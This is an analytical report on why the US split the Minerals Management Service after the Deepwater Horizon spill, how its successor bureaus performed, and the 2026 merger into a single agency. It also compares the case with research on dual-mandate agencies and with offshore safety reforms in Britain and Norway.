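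The commission nevertheless thought the government should have made such mistakes less likely. In its findings on regulation, reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), the commission says that MMS left many critical drilling decisions to the industry. MMS did not require a negative-pressure test or explain how to perform one, and it had no detailed rules for testing the cement. The crew ran a negative-pressure test anyway, so merely requiring one would have changed nothing, but a rule that defined a passing result and required crews to stop without one might have prevented the disaster.

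The commission's findings support several explanations for why MMS had no such rule, but they don't show how much each one mattered. The commission thought the agency had, from its creation, "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). It also found that MMS lacked money and technical expertise, and warned against blaming the agency alone. Drilling had become riskier as companies moved into deeper water, but the commission found that "more sophisticated oversight" had not followed (quoted in Grossman 2011).

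### Did the need for revenue weaken safety?

Many critics blamed the 1982 merger of revenue collection with offshore regulation. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, argues that Watt's decision to combine them led directly to the spill. MMS could collect royalties only if companies produced oil, and strict regulation might slow production. From 1993 the agency could also fund part of its budget from the money it collected. By the late 1990s this money often covered 40 to 50 per cent of its discretionary budget, so MMS seemed to have a stake in the industry's growth.

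Carrigan thinks this explanation is mostly wrong, because the people who collected the money had little to do with the people who regulated drilling. Watt's department had separated them so that scientists would not neglect revenue again. The table shows the percentage of MMS employees in each kind of job who, in September 2008, worked in Colorado, the centre of revenue collection, and in Louisiana, the centre of offshore work. The rest worked elsewhere.

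| Type of job | Colorado | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Business and industry | 73.5% | 3.7% |
| Accounts and budgets | 56.3% | 0.4% |
| Administration and technology | 18.6% | 31.9% |
| Engineering and investigation | 4.9% | 69.3% |
| Natural and social sciences | 4.0% | 62.5% |
| All employees | 27.4% | 33.8% |

The offshore and revenue staff did not share information well, and their computer systems were only partly linked. When offshore staff found that a company had misreported its production, they did not pass on the corrected figures, and the revenue staff might not learn of the error for years. If offshore staff had been sacrificing safety to raise revenue, they would presumably have taken more care to help the government collect it.

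Carrigan also points out that Congress was much less satisfied with MMS's revenue work than with its safety work. Between 1986 and 2009, congressional auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue collection and seven mainly about its offshore work. This counts against the view that MMS sacrificed safety to succeed at revenue collection. It is weaker evidence that safety was in good order, because auditors can overlook a danger that has not yet caused an accident.

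The budget arrangement gave MMS less reason to be lenient than critics supposed. Carrigan explains that the agency could keep some of the rent on leases that were not yet producing oil, but none of the royalties on leases that were. Companies stopped paying rent once production began, so approving wells quickly would, if anything, have cost MMS money. Congress also fixed the amount the agency could keep. In fiscal year 1998 MMS expected to hand over to the Treasury $27 million in rent above that amount, so leasing a few more tracts would not have increased its budget.

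The revenue mission may also have harmed safety by competing for money. Between 1983 and 1997, offshore staff fell from almost 1,100 to 853, while revenue staff grew from 466 to 691. Carrigan finds that, before Congress let MMS keep rent for its general offshore work, each extra $1 million for revenue collection was associated with about $2.1 million less for offshore work. Revenue collection can have absorbed at most about half of that loss. But when Congress wanted to repair the royalty system, the offshore budget was an obvious place to look for savings.

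Carrigan's evidence is also mainly about ordinary staff. He acknowledges that senior officials who dealt with both revenue and regulation might have weakened safety, although the critics' evidence is not about them. Even so, his argument makes it unlikely that inspectors in Louisiana overlooked faulty equipment to help the revenue staff in Colorado.

### Leasing, safety and politics

Leasing and safety were much closer together. The same offshore division evaluated tracts, leased them, reviewed their environmental effects and regulated the drilling, mostly from offices along the Gulf. When the Interior Department planned the breakup in 2010, it expected to move the revenue office out within months, but described the offshore work as "tightly interconnected". Carrigan accepts that this arrangement could create a conflict, but argues that leasing took priority over safety because politicians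 and the public wanted more oil.

His best evidence is that the agency's priorities changed while its structure stayed much the same. MMS officials testified at 21 congressional hearings that dealt with offshore regulation from 1982 to 1993, but at only two from 1994 to 2009. Congress protected regulation more than leasing when it cut the offshore budget before 1996, but funding for leasing grew faster than funding for regulation when it increased the budget afterwards.

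Congress also passed laws that promoted offshore drilling. In 1995 it reduced royalties on deepwater leases to encourage drilling there. The average water depth at the Gulf's producing oil wells increased by less than four feet a month in the five years before that law and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after, though better technology probably explains some of the acceleration. A 2006 law ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Carrigan writes that it would have been surprising if the agency had studied the environmental risks properly on that schedule.

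Presidents of both parties wanted MMS to cooperate with the industry or to open more of the sea to drilling. President Clinton's administration gave the agency awards for streamlining its work and becoming "customer focused". In 2008 President George W. Bush lifted the executive ban on drilling in most protected waters. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". Public support for putting the environment first had also fallen. In Gallup polls that Carrigan cites, almost four times as many Americans prioritized environmental protection as prioritized economic growth in 1991, but by early 2010 slightly more chose growth.

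The spill record made this confidence seem reasonable. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970, but only 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. But as Carrigan notes, a long run without a major spill is poor evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

He also offers a more sympathetic explanation of why MMS trusted companies like BP. During the 1990s, small, inexperienced firms were taking over older wells in shallow water while MMS was losing staff. MMS concentrated its inspections on these firms and worked with the large companies to develop standards for deep water, where nobody had much experience. A regulator that cared only about safety might have done the same, but the decision left MMS dependent on the large companies' knowledge of deep water, where an accident would be hardest to stop.

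### Which explanation fits which failure

Conflicting missions best explain the weak environmental reviews. The official who objected to Childs's finding was responsible for both the lease sale and the science. A separate environmental office could at least have refused to rewrite the finding. Political pressure may explain why headquarters wanted the sale so badly, but it worked through a manager who had authority over both the sale and the science.

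Congress deserves more of the blame for the lack of inspectors. It controlled the agency's budget and the maximum fine, and a bureau devoted to safety would have depended on it for both. But MMS itself failed to train the inspectors it had and left them off its list of critical jobs. Those failures may reflect the low status of safety work in an agency that cared more about production, but they could also be ordinary bad management.

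The cause of the missing rules for deepwater wells is harder to identify. In 1991, MMS began discussing safety management systems with the industry, which are plans for how a company will control the hazards of its work. The industry's trade association wrote a standard, and MMS left it voluntary until after the spill. Nineteen years is too long to blame on a shortage of engineers, especially since the standard already existed. Reluctance to burden the industry is a better explanation, but the available evidence does not show whether that reluctance came from the agency's leasing mission or from the politicians above it.

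Carrigan doubts that a single-purpose regulator would have behaved very differently. He suggests that critics would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted the demand for cheap energy. He is probably right that it could not have stopped the move into deep water, which Congress had encouraged by law. But it could have written a clear rule for negative-pressure tests without stopping drilling. Such a rule would have cost companies little, and neither Congress nor the public had asked MMS to do without one.

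## What did breaking up the Minerals Management Service achieve, and why was it partly reversed?

Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS on May 19, 2010, while oil was still flowing from the Macondo well and three days before President Obama announced the commission to investigate the disaster. He could move quickly because he didn't need a new law. MMS had existed since 1982 only "by virtue of Secretarial Order", as he told its 1,700 employees in the Interior Department's *Secretary's Priority Message* (2010), so his own Order 3299 was enough to replace it.

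The breakup took more than sixteen months. After the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) split off, the rest of the agency, under a new name, continued to lease tracts and regulate drilling until October 2011. Two new bureaus then opened, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) for leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) for safety.

The final version of the order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), let BSEE inspect facilities, summon witnesses, fine companies and suspend or cancel their operations. BSEE also reviewed drilling permits and wrote safety rules. BOEM planned and held lease sales, approved companies' exploration plans and carried out environmental reviews. BOEM was therefore responsible for both lease sales and the science that might delay them, even though some of the best evidence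 of conflict at MMS came from an Alaska biologist whose manager rewrote his findings before a sale.

### What the national commission wanted

The National Oil Spill Commission published its report in January 2011, between the two stages of the breakup. According to Safety+Health, the commission called the reorganisation a "significant improvement" but thought safety officials still needed protection from pressure to increase production and revenue. Co-chairman William Reilly said, "We think it's not enough," in a report carried by the radio station KUNC (2011).

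The commission wanted a new safety agency inside the Interior Department but completely separate from leasing, the engineering magazine ENR reported. Its director would have a background in science and management. According to E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011), the director would serve a fixed term to be "insulated from the inevitable political influences".

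The commission also wanted lease revenues to pay for the regulators. It recommended the "safety case" used in the North Sea, in which a company must show the regulator how it will control an operation's hazards before starting it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, reviewed the results twelve years later. Their *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found that Congress had not adopted the funding plan and that BSEE had chosen a different safety system, though it already used something like a safety case for deepwater projects.

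| | The commission's proposal | BSEE |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Congress and the president | The interior secretary, by order |
| Director | Serves a fixed term | No fixed term; reports to the assistant secretary who also oversees leasing |
| Responsibilities | All aspects of offshore drilling safety | Shares them with BOEM, the Coast Guard and the pipeline regulator |
| Money | Lease revenues | Budgets from Congress, helped by inspection fees |

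The first row of the table turned out to matter most. If Congress had created the safety agency by law, no interior secretary could have abolished it by signing an order. A fixed term, by contrast, might not protect a director now that the Supreme Court has decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### BSEE's troubled first years

BSEE had a single mission but was still not well run. In February 2016, more than four years after it opened, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that its investigators relied on procedures from before the spill, which did not require them to plan an investigation or document their evidence. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) also found that BSEE had no criteria for choosing between warnings, fines and other penalties. BSEE acknowledged in its planning documents that this led to inconsistent decisions. The bureau had hired a consultant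 in 2012 to assess its oversight and again in 2013 to design better enforcement tools, but it did not act on the assessment or use the tools.

GAO was also concerned about whom BSEE's environmental staff reported to. In 2011 the bureau had them report to a division chief at headquarters rather than to regional managers, so that environmental problems would get enough attention. In February 2015 BSEE put them back under the regional directors, and GAO found no explanation in the bureau's planning documents. At MMS this would have been a serious setback, because regional managers there could also be responsible for lease sales. BSEE's regional directors had no leases to sell, so the change was probably less harmful.

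A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) described more unfinished work. The law requires every offshore facility to be inspected at least once a year. In 2012 BSEE began designing extra inspections for the most dangerous facilities, but its headquarters made little use of regional staff who had already tried similar methods. BSEE halted a trial of the extra inspections in 2016 after finding problems with its risk model and unclear instructions for inspectors. It also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance but had adopted none. In February 2017 GAO added the offshore restructuring to its list of high-risk government programmes.

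The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, was much more positive that March. *Differing views on BSEE performance* (Bailey, 2017) reported that the academy praised BSEE's inspection and permitting programmes and recommended that the bureau remain independent. But BSEE had paid about $450,000 for the study, and GAO objected that the academy had instructions to work cooperatively with BSEE's leaders and to rely more on documents than on in-depth interviews. The Interior Department rejected GAO's findings and said that regional staff had helped to design the new inspections.

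GAO's complaints mostly concern poor management, and nothing in them suggests that BSEE neglected safety to help sell leases. Reorganising itself caused some of the delay. In January 2015 BSEE cancelled a contract to develop performance measures because it wanted to finish rearranging its offices first.

### Safety before and after the split

Inspection figures improved most clearly. According to yearly figures from BSEE (2024), the average number of inspectors rose from 77 in 2010 to 134 in 2023, while the number of production platforms fell from 3,389 to 1,469. The number of platforms per inspector therefore fell from 44 to 11. Inspectors made fewer visits overall, but the average platform received 1.7 visits a year, up from 1.2.

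Inspectors also recorded fewer violations on production platforms, 1,105 in 2023 compared with 2,795 in 2010. This could mean that companies behaved better or that inspectors became more lenient. Recorded violations in drilling and other well operations fell from 282 in 2016 to 111 in 2017, even though inspectors visited those operations more often. BSEE's structure had not changed, but President Trump had taken office that January. "Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile," a chapter in a 2023 National Academies review, cautions that the number of citations can change with an administration's policies.

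The record on accidents is mixed. The table gives rates calculated from BSEE's figures. Regulators used to call a loss of well control a blowout. The injury figures exclude Covid-19 cases.

| | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–20 | 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active drilling rigs, yearly average | 109 | 109 | 67 | 58 |
| Losses of well control | 16 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Losses of well control per 10 million hours of drilling work | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
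| Oil spills over 1 barrel per 100 million barrels produced | 3.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Injuries causing lost or restricted work, per million hours | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The injury rate fell by about a third, but experts do not think injury rates predict disasters. Losses of well control are closer to what happened at Macondo, and their rate fell for several years before rising to about twice its starting level. BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* then lists none for 2024 or 2025, with a warning that investigations may change its totals. Leasing and safety were in separate bureaus throughout, so something other than the structure must explain the swings. With so few events, chance may explain part of them.

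Comparing these years with the years before the split is even harder. Companies did not report working hours consistently before 2010, so nobody can calculate a reliable earlier rate. The counts are uncertain too. BSEE's current page lists 15 losses of well control from 2007 to 2010 and five in 2011, which would mean the yearly number rose. An archived government page, *Incident Statistics and Summaries 1996-2012 ytd* (2012), lists 25 and three, which would mean it fell by about half. The current page uses fiscal years for that period and the archived one uses calendar years, but that may not explain the whole difference.

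Some improvements also began under MMS. According to BSEE's page, spills of at least one barrel of oil, drilling mud or chemicals fell from 73 in 2007 to 28 in 2010, and to nine by 2025.

No spill since 2010 has been nearly as large as Macondo, which released an estimated 4.9 million barrels. The largest between 2011 and 2023, in 2017, released about 16,000 barrels. But the National Academies point out that after several deadly offshore accidents around the world in the 1980s, about twenty years passed before the next major disasters. Fifteen years without one is therefore weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

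### What else changed after the spill

Companies now drill less and have removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water, which leaves fewer places where an accident could happen. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) attributes the reduction in small wells to economics and demand, not to safety policy. Accident rates per hour worked correct for some of this decline in activity, unlike raw accident counts.

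New rules probably did more for safety than the reorganisation. The National Academies call the requirement for safety and environmental management systems, which made the industry's voluntary standard compulsory, potentially the most significant reform after Macondo. The government issued the first version soon after the spill, before it had separated leasing from safety, which suggests the disaster gave officials the authority or resolve they had lacked.

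The requirement still has gaps. Independent auditors now check the systems, but they found that some companies were much more committed than others. BSEE also cannot impose the systems directly on contractors, who do at least 80 per cent of offshore work.

In 2016 BSEE issued a well-control rule with stricter standards for blowout preventers and a minimum safety margin during drilling. A second rule required an outside expert to verify that production equipment could withstand the most extreme conditions it might face. In 2018 BSEE dropped that requirement, and in 2019 it let companies ask for exemptions from parts of the well-control rule. The National Academies say the 2019 version kept the important reforms. Still, the same single-mission bureau tightened the rules and then loosened them after the presidency changed hands.

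Congress also provided more money, including enough to nearly double the number of inspectors in the Gulf. The split may have helped secure this money, since a separate safety budget lets legislators pay for inspectors without also paying for lease sales. But the number of inspectors had already risen by a third in 2011, and BSEE existed for only the last three months of that year.

Companies also updated more than 250 safety standards and spent billions of dollars on equipment to cap a leaking deepwater well. Such equipment had taken weeks to develop during the Macondo spill. Having it ready should make a blowout less damaging, even if blowouts remain as likely as before.

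The summary of the National Academies' review credits the improvement since Macondo to management systems, stricter rules, better data, training and inspections that focus on the largest risks. It does not list the reorganisation, although the review elsewhere praises BSEE's "singular focus on safety". The review also found no compelling evidence that either MMS or BSEE had acted improperly in its oversight. That seems too generous to MMS, given what the inspector general learned about its environmental reviews.

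Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, says the split put an official responsible only for offshore safety in the regular meetings between the department's political leaders and its bureau heads. Before 2011, he told Northey and Stevenson (2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*), offshore safety had largely come up only after an accident. This is one official's recollection, though he worked under both arrangements. He does not use it to argue against the merger, and he thinks a combined agency could give safety the same prominence if its leaders wanted to.

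### Why Interior reunited leasing and safety

Ryan Zinke, President Trump's first interior secretary, considered recombining BOEM and BSEE in 2017. Doug Burgum announced the merger in April 2026, and on July 10 he signed Order 3451, which created the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA). MMA received all the staff, powers and duties of the two bureaus, and their regulations stayed in force.

In the order, the Interior Department says the two bureaus duplicated each other's executives, administration and computer systems. They also had offices in the same cities, including New Orleans and Anchorage, and spent time coordinating work that one bureau could do alone. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, agreed that two overlapping agencies can cause delays and inconsistent decisions.

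This complaint has some merit. Even the National Academy of Public Administration, which supported BSEE's independence, found that the two bureaus depended heavily on each other and needed a better way to settle disagreements. But a secretary can combine computer systems and personnel offices without combining the people who sell leases with the people who inspect rigs. By May, Burgum was already moving communications, technology and personnel staff into his own office.

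Burgum's second argument is that companies' failures, not "organizational deficiencies" at MMS, were the main cause of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. He is right about what happened on the rig, but the national commission also found that combining leasing and safety had led to "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" that weakened MMS. Catching companies' mistakes is a large part of a safety regulator's job, so the mistakes BP and its contractors made do not settle whether MMS was well organised.

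A better argument for the merger is that the main safety reforms are now in regulations. If rules and inspectors account for most of the improvement since 2010, as seems likely, a merger that keeps both might do little harm. But officials still decide which exemptions to grant and which rules to rewrite. Burgum wrote that the reforms remained "in full force and effect". In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, the environmental group NRDC had already accused the administration of "gutting" the well-control rule.

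The order also gives a promotional reason for the merger, which is to help advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities". The director of MMA now has an explicit dual mandate to carry out those priorities and to expand and modernise safety inspections.

Burgum says he is leaving revenue collection with ONRR to avoid conflicts of interest between the people who regulate drilling and the people who collect money from it.

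### The critics and the months since July

Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the federal response to the 2010 spill, expects leasing to dominate the combined agency. She also rejects efficiency as the main test, because safety rules are supposed to slow companies down when they do something dangerous. Her point is fair for decisions such as drilling permits, but it does not justify keeping two sets of computer systems.

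Congress has not taken a side. Several Republicans supported the plan, Democrats who knew about it disliked it, and some senators seemed not to have heard of it (Stevenson, 2026, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*). On July 8 four Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight. GAO confirmed receiving the request and was considering whether and when to take it up, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article republished by the office of Jared Huffman, a California congressman who was one of the four.

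Staff cuts may be a bigger danger than the merger. Northey and Stevenson report that BOEM and BSEE together had 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in April 2026, and that the Trump administration has proposed cutting that to 874. The agencies' work is also growing, because a 2025 budget law requires more oil and gas lease sales in the Gulf and off Alaska, and the administration wants MMA to start an offshore mining industry. Burgum told Congress that he wanted "more inspectors" and fewer support staff. Cruickshank says that MMA could reassign people who used to work on wind power, and that new leases will create extra work only if companies decide to develop them.

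The problems in Alaska began before the merger. In the autumn of 2025, BSEE's top safety official there wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" for the existing amount of leasing. His bureau had no leasing duties, but that separation did not protect him. The administration put him on leave after the press reported his comment.

MMA has moved quickly on its promotional work. Within a week of the order, it released a proposed leasing notice for offshore critical minerals (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). Later in July, it signed a memorandum with the NRC to prepare for possible nuclear power projects at sea (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances Planning for Offshore Nuclear Energy Projects*). BOEM would probably have done much of this without the merger, since it already handled mineral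 leasing.

On August 3 the Interior Department, acting through MMA, proposed changes to the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department promised to maintain "strong safety and environmental oversight" (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). This was the Trump administration's second attempt to relax the Arctic requirements (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The first came while BOEM and BSEE were separate, so the merger cannot be the reason for the policy.

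### Which separation mattered more?

Order 3451 keeps revenue collection apart from the regulation of drilling, but Carrigan's staffing figures suggest that the two had little to do with each other in MMS's daily work. Still, there is a reason other than Burgum's to keep ONRR separate. Revenue collection seems to have drawn money away from offshore work at MMS, and separate budgets may make that less likely to happen again.

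The order removes the separation between leasing and safety, where the evidence of conflict was stronger. MMA's director will face the same kind of pressure to meet leasing deadlines that MMS managers faced, because Congress has required particular lease sales and any delay will be obvious.

The merger changes little in some respects, because BOEM and BSEE already reported to the same assistant secretary, and BOEM already handled both lease sales and environmental reviews.

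The main loss from the merger is probably in ordinary disagreements that never reach a cabinet secretary or a newspaper. Suppose BSEE's engineers wanted six more weeks to examine a deepwater well and BOEM's leasing staff objected. With separate bureaus, the two directors could each take their case to the assistant secretary, who would at least know that the safety bureau was worried. MMA's director can settle the same dispute without telling anyone outside the agency.

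MMA could avoid some of this through its internal design, for example by giving its safety chief direct access to the assistant secretary and making sure that inspectors never report to managers responsible for leasing. The order gives the director until April 2027 to decide who will have authority over safety and environmental enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspection. But a later director could undo such arrangements even more easily than Burgum undid Salazar's.

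## What do other agencies and other countries show?

People study the AEC and MMS because something went wrong at each. Hardly anyone writes about an agency that combines promotion and safety for decades without a scandal. To judge whether the combination usually does harm, a researcher has to look at agencies that were not chosen for their failures. Carrigan, whose study of MMS blamed politics more than the agency's structure, did this for most of the American federal government.

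Between 2002 and 2008, examiners at the White House budget office used a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool to rate the purpose, planning, management and results of nearly every federal programme. Carrigan used only the results score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far a programme achieved its goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes into one score for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money. He called an agency "multiple-purpose" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

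| What the agency does | Number of agencies | Average results score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.30 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.20 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.90 | 29.1% |
| All agencies | 144 | 54.55 | 31.4% |

The mixed agencies did worst, but they might have had something else in common, such as small budgets. Carrigan therefore ran a regression, which estimates how much one factor matters among agencies that are alike in the other factors measured. In simplified form, his equation is

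score = a + b × mixed + c × political lean + d × log(funding) + error.

"Mixed" is 1 for an agency that combines regulation with other work and 0 for any other agency, so b is the gap between the two kinds. Carrigan estimated b at −9.5 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The gap was again 9.5 points when he compared agencies within the same department, so that differences between departments could not affect the result.

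This is a large average difference, but it is a poor guide to any particular agency's score. Scores varied so much that, if they followed a bell curve, a randomly picked mixed agency would outscore a randomly picked agency of the other kind more than a third of the time. Together, the factors in the first regression explain only about 11 per cent of the variation.

### Both halves do badly

Carrigan also scored regulatory and other programmes separately within the 38 mixed agencies. The regulatory programmes averaged 49.00 and the others 48.23, which is practically the same. If these agencies had routinely sacrificed regulation to their other work, the regulatory score should have been clearly lower.

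That is a problem for the usual account of dual mandates, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The averages could hide opposite failures, because they would still match if half the agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected everything else. The scores also depend on goals that examiners could check. In the multitask model, staff neglect the work that outsiders cannot measure, and an examiner who looks at measured results may not notice. An offshore agency whose inspectors completed every planned inspection but hurried through them could earn a good regulatory score until a well blew out.

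Most of the mixed agencies were not promoting an industry either. They included the Internal Revenue Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service. A regulator that also hands out research grants has two jobs, but it may have no reason to be lenient with anyone it regulates.

Carrigan (2018) examined this difference in a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, and found that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor results. The AEC fits this description closely, since it offered subsidies and free fuel to the utilities whose reactors it licensed.

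However, confusion about goals explains only part of the gap in the original data. Carrigan measured this confusion with federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, which asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. Taking the answers into account reduced the gap between mixed and other agencies from 9.5 points to 8.2, about 14 per cent. When he compared agencies within the same department, the answers made no difference. Carrigan suspects that most of the gap comes from the difficulty of coordinating tasks that depend on one another.

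The burden of doing several things does not seem to explain the lower scores by itself. Carrigan tested six other kinds of work, including grants, loans and research, to see whether agencies that combined them with something else also scored lower. The difference was statistically significant only for agencies that combined direct services to the public with other work. Some of the other estimates were also negative but too imprecise to rule out chance, so regulation may be less unusual than the tests suggest.

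### How far to trust the scores

The White House produced the ratings, and it was judging agencies that mostly worked for the president. Under George W. Bush, agencies that outside experts considered conservative scored higher. A difference in political lean about as large as that between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department corresponded to 11 points, slightly more than the penalty for mixing regulation with other work. Carrigan adjusted for political lean, but his measure covered whole departments, not the agencies inside them.

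He argues that the ratings still contain useful information. Agencies took part in the process and could appeal, several offices reviewed the scores, and random errors by examiners would make a real gap harder to find rather than create a false one. This argument is persuasive about random errors, but it does not address the possibility that examiners systematically found it harder to recognise success at agencies with several jobs.

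A high score also doesn't mean that an agency's goals were good. A review of Carrigan's book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that a heavy-handed regulator might score well while efficiently destroying an industry. A lenient regulator could also score well by meeting lenient goals.

The most serious limitation is that Carrigan compared different agencies at roughly the same time rather than following any agency through a merger or breakup. The budget office updated only some of its ratings each year, so he could not track changes reliably. Congress may give mixed missions to agencies with unusually difficult problems, such as managing public land that ranchers, miners and hikers all want to use. Those agencies might do just as badly after a split. Carrigan's estimate that separation is "associated with" a 20 per cent higher score for the average mixed agency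 is therefore not a forecast of what a breakup would achieve.

### When one agency is better than two

Despite these results, Carrigan thinks that combining regulation with other work is sometimes the better choice. His argument distinguishes goals from tasks. Selling oil leases and preventing spills are conflicting goals, but both require the same knowledge of what lies under the seabed. At MMS, the specialists who estimated how much oil a tract held also helped the regulators. Two separate agencies would have to share these specialists, each hire their own, or do without them.

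Carrigan develops this into a mathematical model in which a politician decides whether to give two goals to one agency or to two. In the model, separate agencies have fixed resources, while a combined agency can shift its resources when conditions change. The combined agency also knows more about those conditions than the politician does.

Combining the two jobs in one agency can help when one needs more staff and the other needs fewer. Suppose a government has 12 staff for offshore leasing and safety, and each job normally needs six. After a hurricane, safety needs nine people and leasing only three. If there are two agencies with six staff each, the safety agency is three people short while three people at the leasing agency have nothing to do. A combined agency can move those three to safety and have enough staff for both jobs. In a drilling boom, however, both jobs might need nine people.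 Moving staff would then only shift the shortage from one job to the other, so the combined agency would have no advantage.

The combined agency's managers also need to know which goal the politician puts first. If they are unsure, they will hedge by dividing staff more evenly than they should. In the hurricane year they might leave six people on each job, which is no better than having two agencies. Carrigan finds that this uncertainty does the most damage when conditions affect the two goals differently, which is also when the freedom to move staff is most valuable. His model favours one agency when the tasks need close coordination and the politician badly wants both goals achieved, and two when staff cannot tell which goal comes first and the work overlaps little.

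In the model, an agency succeeds when it does what the politician wants, which is a weakness for anyone concerned with safety. A combined agency would count as successful if it moved inspectors to leasing because the president wanted more oil. The deepwater boom of the 1990s brought MMS more lease sales and revenue but spread its inspectors more thinly. The ability to move resources towards safety should have been especially valuable then, but Congress favoured leasing and MMS followed that preference.

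A regulator can still have competing goals after losing its promotional role. Carrigan and Poole describe the political scientist Sharon Gilad's comparison of bank regulators in Britain and Israel before the 2008 financial crisis. Both had to keep banks from taking excessive risks and to protect customers from unfair treatment, and both came under public pressure to do more for customers. The Israeli supervisors resisted because they saw their main job as keeping the banks sound. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which wanted to be a world leader in regulation, put great effort into the treatment of customers and neglected the banks' risks. Britain was then more exposed to the crisis. The two regulators had similar structures, so the difference came from how their staff understood the job.

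### Britain after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that he sharply criticised both the platform's operator, Occidental, and the department's safety inspectorate.

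Cullen wanted one regulator for all aspects of offshore safety, with specialist inspectors and enough resources. He recommended putting it in the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1990), he favoured the HSE only "on balance". The government accepted his advice.

In April 1991 ministerial responsibility for offshore safety moved from the energy secretary to the employment secretary. This separation went further than the American one of 2011, which left leasing and safety under the same assistant secretary. The HSE's new Offshore Safety Division took over work from the Energy and Transport departments (Barrell 1992). The departments' specialists moved with the work, but Tony Barrell, who led the division, came from the HSE.

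The old inspectorate had also been short of staff. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *North Sea Safety*, the MP Robert Hughes said that Cullen's report had "devastatingly exposed" the shortages, and asked for a promise that the new division would not have them. By March 1991 the chairman of the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE, saw a need for many more staff in Aberdeen, the centre of the British oil industry (Hansard, 1991). In a debate on the same day, an energy minister rejected the criticism of the department's inspectors and praised their competence (Hansard, 1991). If Hughes was right, some of the inspectorate's failings came from a lack of staff, and the Department of Energy could have hired more without giving up its safety role.

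The rules changed at the same time. Under Cullen's scheme, the operator of each platform had to submit a safety case, the kind of hazard plan that the American commission recommended after Macondo. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* lists requirements such as a refuge from fire and explosion and detailed escape plans. The HSE had to approve each case. Companies then monitored their own safety systems, and the HSE checked that the monitoring worked. Operators finished implementing the scheme in November 1995, according to *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*, an article by an HSE official.

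Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale, but it is hard to say how much the move contributed to this. The HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) studied the effects of the new rules, which is a separate question from whether the Department of Energy could have enforced them. Around the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha in 2018, the HSE warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years and needed to reduce gas leaks, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

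### Norway splits its petroleum directorate

Norway gave its state oil company, Statoil, and its regulator different jobs from the start. In 1972 parliament made Statoil responsible for the state's commercial interests and set up the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate to advise the government and supervise companies. But the directorate was responsible both for helping the country get the most from its oil and gas and for regulating safety. Its safety role grew after the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. In 1985 the government put the directorate in charge of coordinating most of the other agencies that inspected offshore facilities.

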